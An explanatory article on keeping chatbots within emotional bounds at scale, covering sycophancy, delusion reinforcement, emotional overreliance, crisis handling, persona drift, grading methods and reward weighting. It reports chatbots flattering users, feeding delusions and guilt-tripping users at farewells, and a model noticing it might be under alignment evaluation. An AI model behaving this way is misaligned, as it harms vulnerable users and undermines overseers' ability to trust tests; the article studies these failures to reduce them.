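# Keeping chatbots within emotional and behavioural bounds at large scale: the methods and where they fall short

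## What it means to keep a chatbot within bounds, and why scale makes it hard

A chatbot is a program that holds conversations in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use them for office work and homework, and to talk about their marriages, their loneliness and their suicidal thoughts. Developers, and increasingly regulators, therefore set emotional and behavioural bounds, which are limits on how a chatbot may relate to the person using it. For example, it should not flatter people into bad decisions or feed a delusion. These bounds are separate from the more familiar content rules, which limit the facts and instructions a chatbot may give.

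Critics argue that no current method keeps chatbots within these bounds in a large deployment, which means hundreds of millions of users, conversations of any length and a new model every few months. Developers respond that their methods already prevent most bad replies and keep improving.

### Two forms of the claim

The critics' claim has a weak form and a strong form, which are easy to confuse. The weak form is that no method yet keeps chatbots within bounds at large scale, and the strong form is that methods of the present kind cannot, however much engineers refine them.

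Support for the weak form is easy to find. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reported that the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media tested OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers and found that promised guardrails were not working. A failed test of one product is only weak evidence about what a better one could do. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that psychological risk depends so heavily on the user and the context that one-size-fits-all safeguards are ineffective.

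In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) argue that safety tools mostly assess outputs one at a time, while emotional harm builds up over many outputs, none of which need be wrong. Training has the same problem, because the people whose ratings shape a model see individual replies and never see how a month of them affects someone. Asking users whether the chatbot is harming them does not solve this, because they may not recognise the harm. Someone who has drifted away from friends may experience the chatbot's company simply as a comfort. Ifländer and colleagues conclude that extending existing safety frameworks will not be enough. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly argues that a companion chatbot's replies can each be helpful, harmless and honest while months of daily use still produce dependency.

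This is a good argument against methods that assess only single replies, but it is much weaker against methods that assess whole conversations, or one user's conversations over several weeks. Ifländer and colleagues call for that kind of evaluation and write that the harms are "not inevitable properties of AI systems". Whether the strong form of the argument holds therefore depends on which methods count as present ones, and developers have begun to move beyond single replies.

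Developers report progress but do not say they have solved the problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut replies falling short of the company's own standards by 65% to 80% across several areas related to mental health. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports further gains, but calls recognising risk that emerges slowly a "difficult, long-term challenge". Anthropic said in December 2025 that its latest models were "the least sycophantic of any to date", according to the Associated Press (2026).

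Both sides could be right, because cutting bad replies by 80% still leaves a fifth of them. Whether that is good enough depends on how many people receive the remaining bad replies and on where the bounds should be, which even clinicians disagree about.

### Five failures

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or the user's own interests. Suppose a man writes that he skipped his sister's wedding because she once forgot his birthday, and asks whether he was wrong, and the chatbot answers that protecting his peace took courage. Fortune (2026) reported that Stanford researchers studied sycophancy in models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. According to ScienceAlert, people who had talked with an over-affirming AI were more certain afterwards that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship in question.

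Delusion reinforcement occurs when a chatbot's replies confirm or extend a false and harmful belief. For example, a user mentions that the number 11 keeps turning up on her receipts and asks what it could mean. The chatbot accurately says that some numerologists treat 11 as a sign of awakening. She replies that she has stopped sleeping so she won't miss the next one, and the chatbot praises her attentiveness. Real conversations of this kind are much longer. Researchers at Stanford University (2026) read transcripts of 19 conversations in which chatbots had amplified users' distorted beliefs, leading some of them to dangerous acts.

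Emotional reliance means turning to a chatbot for comfort, and it is not harmful in itself. Dupré (2026) reported in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* that a review in the journal *JMIR Mental Health* found short-term reductions in loneliness alongside addiction-like attachment. Reliance becomes emotional overreliance when it is compulsive or exclusive, or damages the person's autonomy. A chatbot can encourage this if, for example, a student writes that she has cancelled on her friends again because talking to it is easier, and it replies that it treasures their evenings too and asks what is on her mind.

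A chatbot mishandles a crisis when it misses signs of danger or responds to them badly. Suppose a user says on Monday that he can't see a way forward. On Thursday, in the same conversation, he asks for help with a note to the neighbour who will be keeping his dog for good. If the chatbot just writes a warm and tactful note, it has missed signs that he may be suicidal. A chatbot can also be too cautious. Zhu and colleagues point to evidence that abrupt refusals can cause distress. Even a correct referral may not be enough. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) tells of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died by suicide after months of confiding in ChatGPT. The chatbot had recommended a crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it.

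In persona drift, a model gradually departs during a conversation from the assistant character its developer trained into it. For example, a user might ask for help with a novel about a lonely ship's computer. Two hundred messages later, he asks about his own divorce, and the chatbot answers in the computer's voice that it has been waiting for someone too. Drift matters mainly because the chatbot may then flatter the user or encourage attachment in ways it would have avoided at the start.

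Few of these replies, including the note about the dog, would trouble a reviewer who saw them alone. The problem is that they don't fit the person's situation, such as what one user said on Monday or how long another has gone without sleep. Their tone gives little warning either. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) found, in tests with simulated users, that harm came mostly from supportive replies that mirrored the user's feelings, and rarely from hostile ones. The tests used only five simulated personalities, so they don't establish how common this pattern is. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), which also relied on simulated users, found that mainstream chatbots struggle to balance empathy with ethical guidance over many turns, and do worse as emotional tension rises.

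Even a chatbot that states only truths can lead someone badly astray, as Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, showed with a simulation. Their simulated user is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and begins at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, choosing each side with a probability equal to her current belief in it.
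2. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence. Each points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot passes one piece on. Usually it picks at random, but with probability π it picks whichever piece best supports the opinion the user has just voiced.
4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, on the assumption that the chatbot picked at random.

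An impartial chatbot (π = 0) passes on misleading evidence 40% of the time, so over many rounds the user drifts towards the truth. If the user has just voiced the false view, a fully sycophantic chatbot (π = 1) passes on misleading evidence whenever at least one of its two pieces is misleading. This happens 1 − (3/5)², or 64%, of the time, so the user drifts towards the false view instead. Each misleading piece multiplies her odds on the false view by 1.5 and makes her more likely to voice it again. Twelve more misleading pieces than accurate ones raise her belief in it from 50% to above 99%.

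Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted the users who reached 99% confidence in the falsehood. With the truthful chatbot, the share was significantly above the impartial baseline even at π = 0.1. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic lowered the share but did not remove the effect. The users are idealised and the settings arbitrary, so these rates are not estimates for real people. Still, the result shows that checking every statement for accuracy is not enough on its own.

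### How a deployed chatbot is put together

A developer first pre-trains a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The resulting model has no consistent manner and can continue a text in the voice of a nurse or a cult leader, depending on how the text starts. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples of good conversations and applies reinforcement learning, which pushes it towards replies that receive a higher score, or reward signal. All of this happens before anyone uses the model, and everyone who uses that version gets the same one.

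When a user sends a message, the application around the model assembles one long text. It begins with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which the user usually does not see. If the product has a memory feature, notes from earlier conversations may follow. The current conversation comes next, including the chatbot's own replies, and the new message comes last. The model produces its answer from this text, so it has no access to earlier conversations unless the application includes material from them. In a long conversation, the system prompt becomes a tiny part of the text, and the exchange with the user makes up nearly all the rest.

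Other programs surround the model. Classifiers, which are models that sort messages or conversations into categories such as "possible self-harm", can check both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. The application can automatically route a message to a different model that the developer thinks is safer, or show a notice on the screen. There may also be human reviewers.

A developer can add a control at almost any of these points. It can change the training, rewrite the system prompt, edit what enters memory, screen messages, or intervene when screening flags a problem. Companies combine these methods. For its October 2025 update, OpenAI retrained the model, routed sensitive conversations to safer models, and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

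The parts have to work together, and detection in particular achieves nothing until something acts on it. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reviewed the transcripts of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had encouraged for nearly a month to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag the chatbot's messages to Brooks, so the means to detect the problem existed, but the conversation continued.

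### The numbers

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT's users show signs of serious distress or attachment. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives the company's weekly users as 1.2 billion in September 2026. The last column of the table below applies the 2025 rates to the 2026 total.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users, 2025 | Share of messages, 2025 | Extrapolation to 1.2 billion weekly users |
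|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | about 840,000 people |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) | about 1.8 million people |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 1.8 million people |

This extrapolation is rough. The rates are a year old, and OpenAI warned at the time that they might change significantly as its methods and users changed. The 1.2 billion figure covers the whole company, but the rates apply only to ChatGPT. Some people show more than one kind of sign, so adding the rows together would count them more than once. NPR did the same calculation for suicidal planning with 900 million users and got 1.35 million people a week.

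These figures also don't show that the chatbot caused anyone's distress. Mental illness exists in every human society, as OpenAI points out, and any service with a billion users will have many who are mentally ill. Some people presumably turn to a chatbot because they are already in trouble. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) describes two people who died by suicide after weeks or months of intense chatbot use, and cautions that such accounts do not establish causation. The question of causation now also arises in lawsuits over deaths. The table gives estimates of how many people a week need a chatbot to respond well. If it responded well to 99% of the 1.8 million who show signs of suicidal planning, 18,000 people a week would still get a poor response.

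### Four tests of a scalable method

A method is scalable if it stays affordable and reliable as conversations get longer and the number of users, languages and model versions grows. Many methods that work in a clinic or laboratory fail this requirement, for different reasons.

The simplest test of a method is its cost per conversation. If a trained person spent five minutes a week on each of those 1.8 million users, the work would take 150,000 hours a week, or 3,750 full-time staff, for one category of risk at one company. OpenAI's actual team for reading disturbing chats is tiny and cannot keep up, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. Software is far cheaper, but a program that rereads the entire conversation after every message becomes expensive as conversations grow.

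A chatbot could fail every user who shows signs of psychosis and still behave properly with more than 99.9% of its users, so a high average score does not show that it is reliable in rare cases. These cases are also hard to detect. OpenAI acknowledges that it must accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. It compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Rarity also makes progress hard to measure, because a small change in the definition of a case can shift the reported rate considerably.

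The third test is reliability over long use. OpenAI conceded in 2025 that its safeguards worked well in short conversations but could become less reliable in long ones, as THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reported. By that October it estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations about self-harm and suicide, which is real progress. But the conversations that worry critics most can be extremely long (Brooks's transcripts run to more than a million words), and dependence may grow over months of separate, ordinary chats.

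Finally, safeguards have to keep working when the model is updated. Developers replace their models several times a year, and each replacement can undo behaviour that took months to establish. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. 量子位's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch of GPT-6 for ChatGPT's free users, describes a more recent case. On OpenAI's test of whether a model avoids fostering emotional reliance in under-18s, the score fell from 0.927 for the outgoing model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to 0.734 for its replacement, GPT-6 Luna, although the new model did better on factual accuracy.

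## Defining acceptable behaviour and measuring it

GPT-6 Luna's score of 0.734 for avoiding emotional reliance depends on the definition of replies that foster reliance and the method of grading replies against that definition. Reasonable people disagree about both, and changing either can change the score even if the chatbot stays the same.

### From a principle to a graded reply

Developers begin with a public document about how their models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec. The company's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a mixture of background values and explicit rules that the company revises as it learns from real use. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced an edition organised around five values, two of which, facilitating human agency and care, bear directly on companionship. According to Newsroom America's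 *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

Anthropic's counterpart is its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI sets rules of action, while Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue. Under the constitution, Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friendship adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled to. Users may rely on Claude for emotional support, but Claude should also care whether they have other good sources of it.

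Statements this general don't settle how to answer a particular message. One example is the rule that a chatbot should respect the user's real-world relationships. In the October 2025 Model Spec, under the heading "Respect real-world ties", OpenAI (2025) made this more specific by barring the assistant from any kind of relationship that undermines the user's capacity or desire for human ones. OpenAI gave this rule "root" authority, the highest level, so neither users nor developers may switch it off. Its guidance on being supportive in mental-health discussions had a lower rank, and users and developers could override it.

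"Undermines" is still too vague to grade with, since a grader can't tell from it how many cancelled dinners are too many. OpenAI therefore writes "taxonomies", its term for detailed guides to the features of sensitive conversations and to the replies it does and doesn't want. Its taxonomy for emotional reliance separates healthy engagement from signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Someone who tells the chatbot about her day before dinner is probably on the healthy side, but she may not be if she regularly skips dinner with her family to keep talking. OpenAI uses the same guides to teach the model and to track its performance. This saves work, but a pattern missing from the guides will also be missing from both the training and the test.

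Graded examples come last. In one from the 2025 Model Spec, a user confesses to developing romantic feelings for the assistant and asks whether that is okay. In the approved reply, the assistant warmly treats the feelings as natural, and as fine so long as they don't affect the user's real-life relationships or lead to withdrawal. In the reply that OpenAI marks as a violation, the assistant claims a special connection and says it sees the user as other people never could. In another example, a user is thinking of giving up on all his friends. In the approved reply, the assistant accepts that a short break can help and asks whether he has told them how he feels. In the violation, the assistant agrees that people let you down and suggests he concentrate on the connection he already has with it.

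Some examples have a middle grade, "minor issues", and one pair shows how a grade depends on context. In the first example, a user believes that television newscasters can read his thoughts. The chatbot remarks that he seems to have noticed a strong link, and asks whether there were times when the newscasters mentioned nothing related. OpenAI grades this reply as compliant. In the second, the user adds that the newscasters are starting to stress him out, and asks why they might be targeting him. OpenAI grades the identical reply as having "minor issues" because it ignores his distress.

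Examples are most useful when the right answer is unclear, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones in the 2026 edition have "overdetermined answers" and give no guidance for difficult cases. His complaint also applies to the companionship examples from 2025. Hardly anyone would defend a chatbot that tells a man to give up on his friends, but it is much harder to say what it should tell a man whose friends really do treat him badly. Even a perfect set of examples would only describe the intended behaviour. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the new edition, quotes OpenAI's admission that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

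### Where support turns into dependence

Research on AI-assisted decisions has a fairly clear definition of overreliance, which is that the user accepts the system's answer when it is wrong. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Reliance to Overreliance* that emotional support has no equivalent, because there is no wrong answer to accept. A threshold based on quantity would require someone to decide how much comfort is too much. They instead look at the character of the reliance, such as whether it is compulsive or exclusive, rather than its amount.

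Their Taxonomy of Relational Risks separates overreliance, which concerns how someone uses the chatbot, from the harm that results. For overreliance, the researchers screened 417 publications, kept 44, and drew from them 14 behaviours visible in a transcript, such as letting the AI decide whether one's emotional reaction was justified. A separate search of research on human and human–AI relationships yielded 35 harms, ranging from individual ones, such as distress or loss of self-trust, to damage to a person's wider social life. A harm counts only if it has a meaningful link to the AI relationship. If a man tells a chatbot about his wife's affair and it responds by asking his name, his anger at that response counts, but his unhappiness about the affair doesn't, because the chatbot didn't cause it.

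Nguyen and colleagues found overreliance behaviours in 63.2% of 114 donated conversations but harms in only 10.5%, so a developer that treated every such behaviour as harm would have flagged about six times as many conversations as it should have. Several of the 14 behaviours on their list are ordinary, such as talking about one's private life or treating the AI as a genuine companion, which one user did by asking it for stories from its "life as a spy". The researchers regard these as weak evidence unless they recur alongside others, such as exclusivity or distress. A developer that prohibited everything on the list would interfere with many harmless conversations.

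Different definitions can also lead to different judgements of the same person. Imagine a retired man in a remote village who talks to a companion app every evening, sees almost nobody and is content. Under OpenAI's 2025 rule, the test is whether the chatbot has undermined his capacity or desire for human company. Perhaps it hasn't, since he had little company before. Under Nguyen and colleagues' definition, the exclusiveness of the arrangement suggests overreliance. Under Anthropic's constitution, much depends on whether, on reflection, he would endorse his reliance, and he might well do so.

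Those who want tighter bounds would say that his contentment proves little. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, accepted in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* that a chatbot's steady attention can meet real needs. But she warned that if people leave more of the listening and soothing to infinitely patient systems, they may come to expect different things of each other. She also worried about making it easier to withdraw from demanding human relationships. An individual user can't see such effects or consent to them on everyone's behalf.

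The opposing case starts with adults who want a warm companion and have few alternatives. Some users credit these apps with making them less lonely or easing suicidal thoughts. Calling their attachment a problem assumes something about how people ought to distribute intimacy, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge about their own taxonomy. Interference can also do harm. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and lost sleep. This is evidence of dependence, but equally evidence that a developer can hurt people by suddenly making a companion colder. OpenAI recognises the danger in general terms in its 2026 Model Spec. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse".

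Part of this dispute disappears if the bound applies to the chatbot's conduct rather than the user's feelings. A contented user loses very little under a rule against disparaging his friends or begging him to stay, but he loses a lot under a rule against becoming attached, which a chatbot can enforce only by guessing at his state of mind. Nguyen and colleagues propose that more intrusive responses should require more evidence, so that a gentle question needs less support than cutting off access. Some disagreement would remain, because some adults want a companion that declares its exclusive love for them, and OpenAI's 2025 rule denies them one. The case for protection is stronger with children. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that their developmental needs differ from those of adults.

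### How far clinicians agree

Experts applying a developer's taxonomy can disagree about whether a reply is acceptable. In 2025 OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to review more than 1,800 chatbot replies in serious mental-health situations, and they agreed on whether a reply was desirable between 71% and 77% of the time.

Some of that agreement is luck, since two people who decided by tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that removes the luck:

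kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two clinicians each call half of all replies bad. By chance, they would both say "bad" for 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, of the replies and both say "good" for another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. If they agree on 74%, kappa is (0.74 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.48, which means they achieve about half of the agreement possible beyond chance. Researchers conventionally call this moderate agreement.

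The assumption that clinicians reject half the replies strongly affects how to interpret their agreement. If they reject fewer, they will agree more often by chance, so the same raw agreement is less impressive.

| Share of replies each clinician calls bad | Chance agreement | Kappa at 71% agreement | Kappa at 74% | Kappa at 77% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| 30% | 58% | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
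| 20% | 68% | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

In automated evaluations that OpenAI published at the same time, the new GPT-5 was rated 91% compliant in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, 92% in other difficult mental-health conversations and 97% in those about emotional reliance. Each test contained more than 1,000 conversations, so chance in selecting them adds an uncertainty of less than two percentage points either way, which matters far less than the disagreement among clinicians.

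A simple model shows how much disagreement between clinicians can affect a score. Assume that every reply has a correct grade and that each clinician independently gets it wrong with the same probability, e. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². For this to equal 0.74, e must be about 0.15. A single clinician would then reject roughly 15 of every 100 good replies, so even a flawless chatbot would score only about 85%. A score of 92% means that 92% of the replies satisfied OpenAI's taxonomy as an automated grader applied it. It can't mean that any given clinician would approve of 92 replies in 100.

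Such a score is still useful for comparing two versions of a model, because the grader applies the same standard to both. A large rise is real progress by that standard, but a gap of two or three points is weak evidence of which model a clinician would prefer. There may also be no correct grade. Suppose some clinicians want a crisis number in every reply about suicidal thoughts, and others think that offering one too soon makes people feel dismissed. Adding more clinicians would average out careless grading but not resolve this disagreement. Whoever writes the taxonomy then has to choose one view, and the score measures how well the model follows it.

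### Tests before release

Before releasing a model, developers run offline evaluations, which are tests on prepared conversations. A random sample of ordinary use would be nearly useless here, because OpenAI estimates that only about 0.01% of messages, or one in 10,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI therefore fills its tests with cases chosen as likely to produce bad replies. It has also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental-health emergencies to its standard testing for new models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports baseline results for both in the August and October 2025 versions. Repeating a test on each new model can expose a decline such as GPT-6 Luna's before most users encounter it.

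A failure rate of 8% on deliberately chosen hard cases doesn't mean that 8% of real replies are bad, as OpenAI cautions. The choice of cases also reflects what the developer already knows. If engineers collect cases that earlier models failed, they may test thoroughly for old failures and miss new kinds.

Developers have thousands of replies to grade for every version of a chatbot, so they rely on automated graders, typically language models that read each reply alongside written criteria. *When Chatbots Accommodate*, an audit of companion chatbots by Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), shows that such a grader can seem sound overall and still fail on important cases. The researchers used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to sort replies into seven kinds, and two of the researchers labelled 300 exchanges by hand as a check. Gemini's agreement with each of them, measured by kappa, was 0.70 and 0.59, which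 is close to the 0.66 they reached with each other.

But one of the seven kinds was replies in which the chatbot pushed back, set a boundary or referred the user to outside help. Gemini found only 29% to 34% of these, although it was right 85% to 92% of the time when it flagged one. If a chatbot did this in 30 replies out of 100, Gemini would flag about ten, so Chu and colleagues treat their figures for this category as lower bounds. The error made chatbots look more accommodating than they were, whereas a grader that missed flattery as often would make a sycophantic chatbot look safe. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, gave the same label as Gemini to 75.6% of the replies in a subsample, but this is limited reassurance because two models can overlook the same things.

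Most of these problems concern single replies. To study long conversations, testers use simulated users, usually played by another language model. In *Stress Testing Chatbots to Make Them Safe*, Frances (2026) interviewed Martin Monperrus, a professor of software technology, and Stenqvist, a software engineer, who are building simulated patients with conditions such as psychosis or an eating disorder. They want to see how a chatbot responds after 20, 50 or 100 exchanges, as the patient grows more distressed or insistent. They say a good therapist accepts the feeling and questions the thought, for instance by asking someone who feels overwhelmed why he believes that nobody cares. The testers would count how often a chatbot instead agrees that nobody understands him and adds that it is there for him.

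Monperrus and Stenqvist overstate the case when they say that AI safety teams do not perform this kind of evaluation. OpenAI had reported tests on long conversations four months earlier, although the tests it described covered requests for self-harm instructions, not growing attachment. Their own method is at an early stage. When Frances interviewed them, practising clinicians had not yet checked whether the simulated patients were realistic or whether the scoring detected what a clinician would notice.

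Even a realistic simulated user has no real friendships, so simulation also can't show whether anyone would withdraw from their friends, only that a chatbot encourages it. All these tests assume that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) weakened that assumption by reporting that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

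### Evidence from real conversations

Developers can avoid the problem of artificial users by measuring behaviour in production traffic, the conversations that real users have with the deployed system. To estimate how often a chatbot mishandles sensitive conversations, a developer first has to find them, usually with an automated detector, and then grade the replies. The estimate does not cover conversations that the detector missed.

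The conversations that a detector misses may well be the ones the chatbot handles worst. Suppose that 1,000 conversations in a week involve a user at risk, and the detector finds 600 of them, mostly those in which the person says outright what is wrong. The chatbot also recognises plain statements, so it responds badly in only 5% of the 600, or 30 conversations. In the other 400 the signs are subtle, and it responds badly in 40%, or 160. The developer would report a failure rate of 5% when the true rate was 19%. These numbers are invented, but such a gap is plausible because the detector and the chatbot may depend on the same cues. OpenAI also keeps revising its taxonomies and methods, which weakens comparisons over time.

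*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's largest published study of this kind, measured how often Claude might weaken people's ability to think and act for themselves. The researchers ran automated classifiers over about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for three kinds of disempowerment. They found severe potential for a distorted picture of reality in roughly one conversation in 1,300, for value judgements that aren't really the user's own in one in 2,100, and for actions out of line with the user's values in one in 6,000. Milder potential was much more common, at between one in 50 and one in 70.

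These rates measure potential for harm rather than actual harm. A user might ask Claude to write every message to her boyfriend and seem ready to send them unaltered, but the transcript rarely shows whether she did or how she felt about it later. The absolute numbers are still large, since ten million conversations at one in 1,300 would include about 7,700 with severe potential for distorting someone's view of reality.

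The study also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to ordinary ones. Ratings fell below average where there were signs that users had acted against their own values or judgement, and some of those users expressed regret. Ratings stayed high where users had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it. This counts against using approval to measure whether a chatbot is within bounds. It also complicates the argument from adult choice, because a person who has adopted a false belief can't weigh it as a harm.

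Independent researchers have no access to a company's traffic, so they ask users to donate transcripts or they recruit participants. Chu and colleagues did both. They collected about 47,000 messages from users and chatbots, drawn from donated conversations with the companion apps Character.AI and Replika and from weekly sessions in which 110 participants talked to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over four weeks. They estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each kind of reply when a user was distressed, asking for help or expressing a significant belief.

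When users expressed distress that came from within, GPT-4.1 was more likely to give practical advice than Character.AI (by 25 percentage points) or Replika (by 30). Replika tended to ask questions and offer warmth, and Character.AI had no dominant approach. Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users progressively fewer follow-up questions. When the distress came from within, it also became more likely to set a boundary or refer users elsewhere than to challenge what they had said.

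It is unclear whether this change serves the rule about real-world relationships. A referral can lead someone back to other people, but a chatbot that has stopped asking questions has less information about whether the person needs a referral. The comparison between products is also weaker than the one over time. Character.AI's users create their own characters, donors choose which conversations to share, and the GPT-4.1 participants used a bare version of the model set up by the researchers. Chu and colleagues therefore describe the contrasts as differences between datasets and settings, not between products alone.

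Another audit, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025), examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In about four out of ten, the app responded with a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something. In the paper's experiments, such replies kept people in the conversation considerably longer. This is unusually clear evidence about conduct, because a grader can recognise a guilt trip without deciding how much attachment is acceptable.

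All transcript studies are limited to what people type. Compulsive returning to the chatbot appeared only once in the conversations Nguyen and colleagues studied, but they caution that this behaviour shows up across sessions and that a transcript may not show it. A user who has stopped seeing friends may also never mention it.

### Evidence from users' lives

Researchers have to ask users whether they are seeing less of their friends. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab did so in a pair of studies published together in March 2025. The platform analysis, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang et al.), used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues in more than three million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. Emotional conversations were uncommon, and a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of them. Very heavy users reported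 more signs of dependence.

A correlation of that kind can't show whether heavy use makes people dependent or whether people inclined to dependence use ChatGPT heavily. The second study, Fang and colleagues' *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, was a randomised trial that assigned 981 participants to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Its nine groups differed in whether people typed, spoke to a neutral voice or spoke to an engaging one, and in whether they talked about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. The participants sent more than 300,000 messages and answered questionnaires on loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

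The results don't support a simple rule against intimate conversation. Compared with people who could talk about anything, those who discussed personal matters ended up slightly lonelier but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Impersonal conversation was associated with greater dependence among heavy users. The voice versions at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank at high levels of use. In every group, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent, and to socialise less with other people.

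That last pattern attracted the most attention, but randomisation doesn't support it, because the researchers assigned the type of conversation and the mode of speaking while participants largely decided how long to talk. Lonely people may have talked for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT left people better or worse off than not using it. Four weeks is short for a dependence that may take many months to develop, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o, the model that participants used, several times.

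## Training the model to behave within bounds

A developer that can grade replies can also use the grades to train the model. This post-training suits large deployments because it changes the model itself, so it affects every conversation and adds nothing to the cost of running each one. But the model learns whatever the grades reward, so any mistake in them reaches every user.

### Ideal replies and reward signals

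OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company post-trains ChatGPT. The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which OpenAI collects ideal replies from human writers or existing models and adjusts the model to make such replies more probable. For the October 2025 update, clinicians wrote some of the ideal replies. In one example OpenAI published with the update, a user says he likes talking to AIs more than to real people. The chatbot thanks him, says it is there to add to what people give him, not to replace them, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. A model trained on many such replies should give a similar answer to a woman who says her friends have become boring by comparison.

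Fine-tuning shows the model good replies but gives it little information about bad ones. Reinforcement learning adds that information. OpenAI gives the model a prompt, scores the replies it writes, and updates it to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it follows the Model Spec and whether users like it. How OpenAI weights these signals can determine whether the model flatters people.

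Take again the man who skipped his sister's wedding and asks whether he was wrong. An honest reply, which tells him that he probably hurt her, scores 0.8 on a signal for following the developer's policy and 0.4 on a signal for user approval. A flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval carries a share w of the total weight and policy carries the rest, the combined scores are:

honest reply = 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.4 × w = 0.8 − 0.4w

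flattering reply = 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The honest and flattering replies score equally when approval has about 29% of the weight. At 20%, the honest reply scores 0.72 and the flattering one 0.66. At 40%, the honest reply scores 0.64 and the flattering one 0.72, so training pushes the model towards flattery.

The tipping point varies by prompt. It equals the honest reply's lead on policy divided by the sum of that lead and the flattering reply's lead on approval. Suppose the man asks instead about the bad novel he has been writing for ten years. Honesty is less welcome here and scores only 0.2 on approval, 0.7 behind flattery. Mild flattery breaks the policy only slightly and scores 0.7 on it, 0.1 behind honesty. The tipping point falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7), or 12.5%. A model trained with approval weighted at 20% would be honest about the wedding but flatter him about the novel,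 so a developer who checked only questions like the one about the wedding would think the weights were safe.

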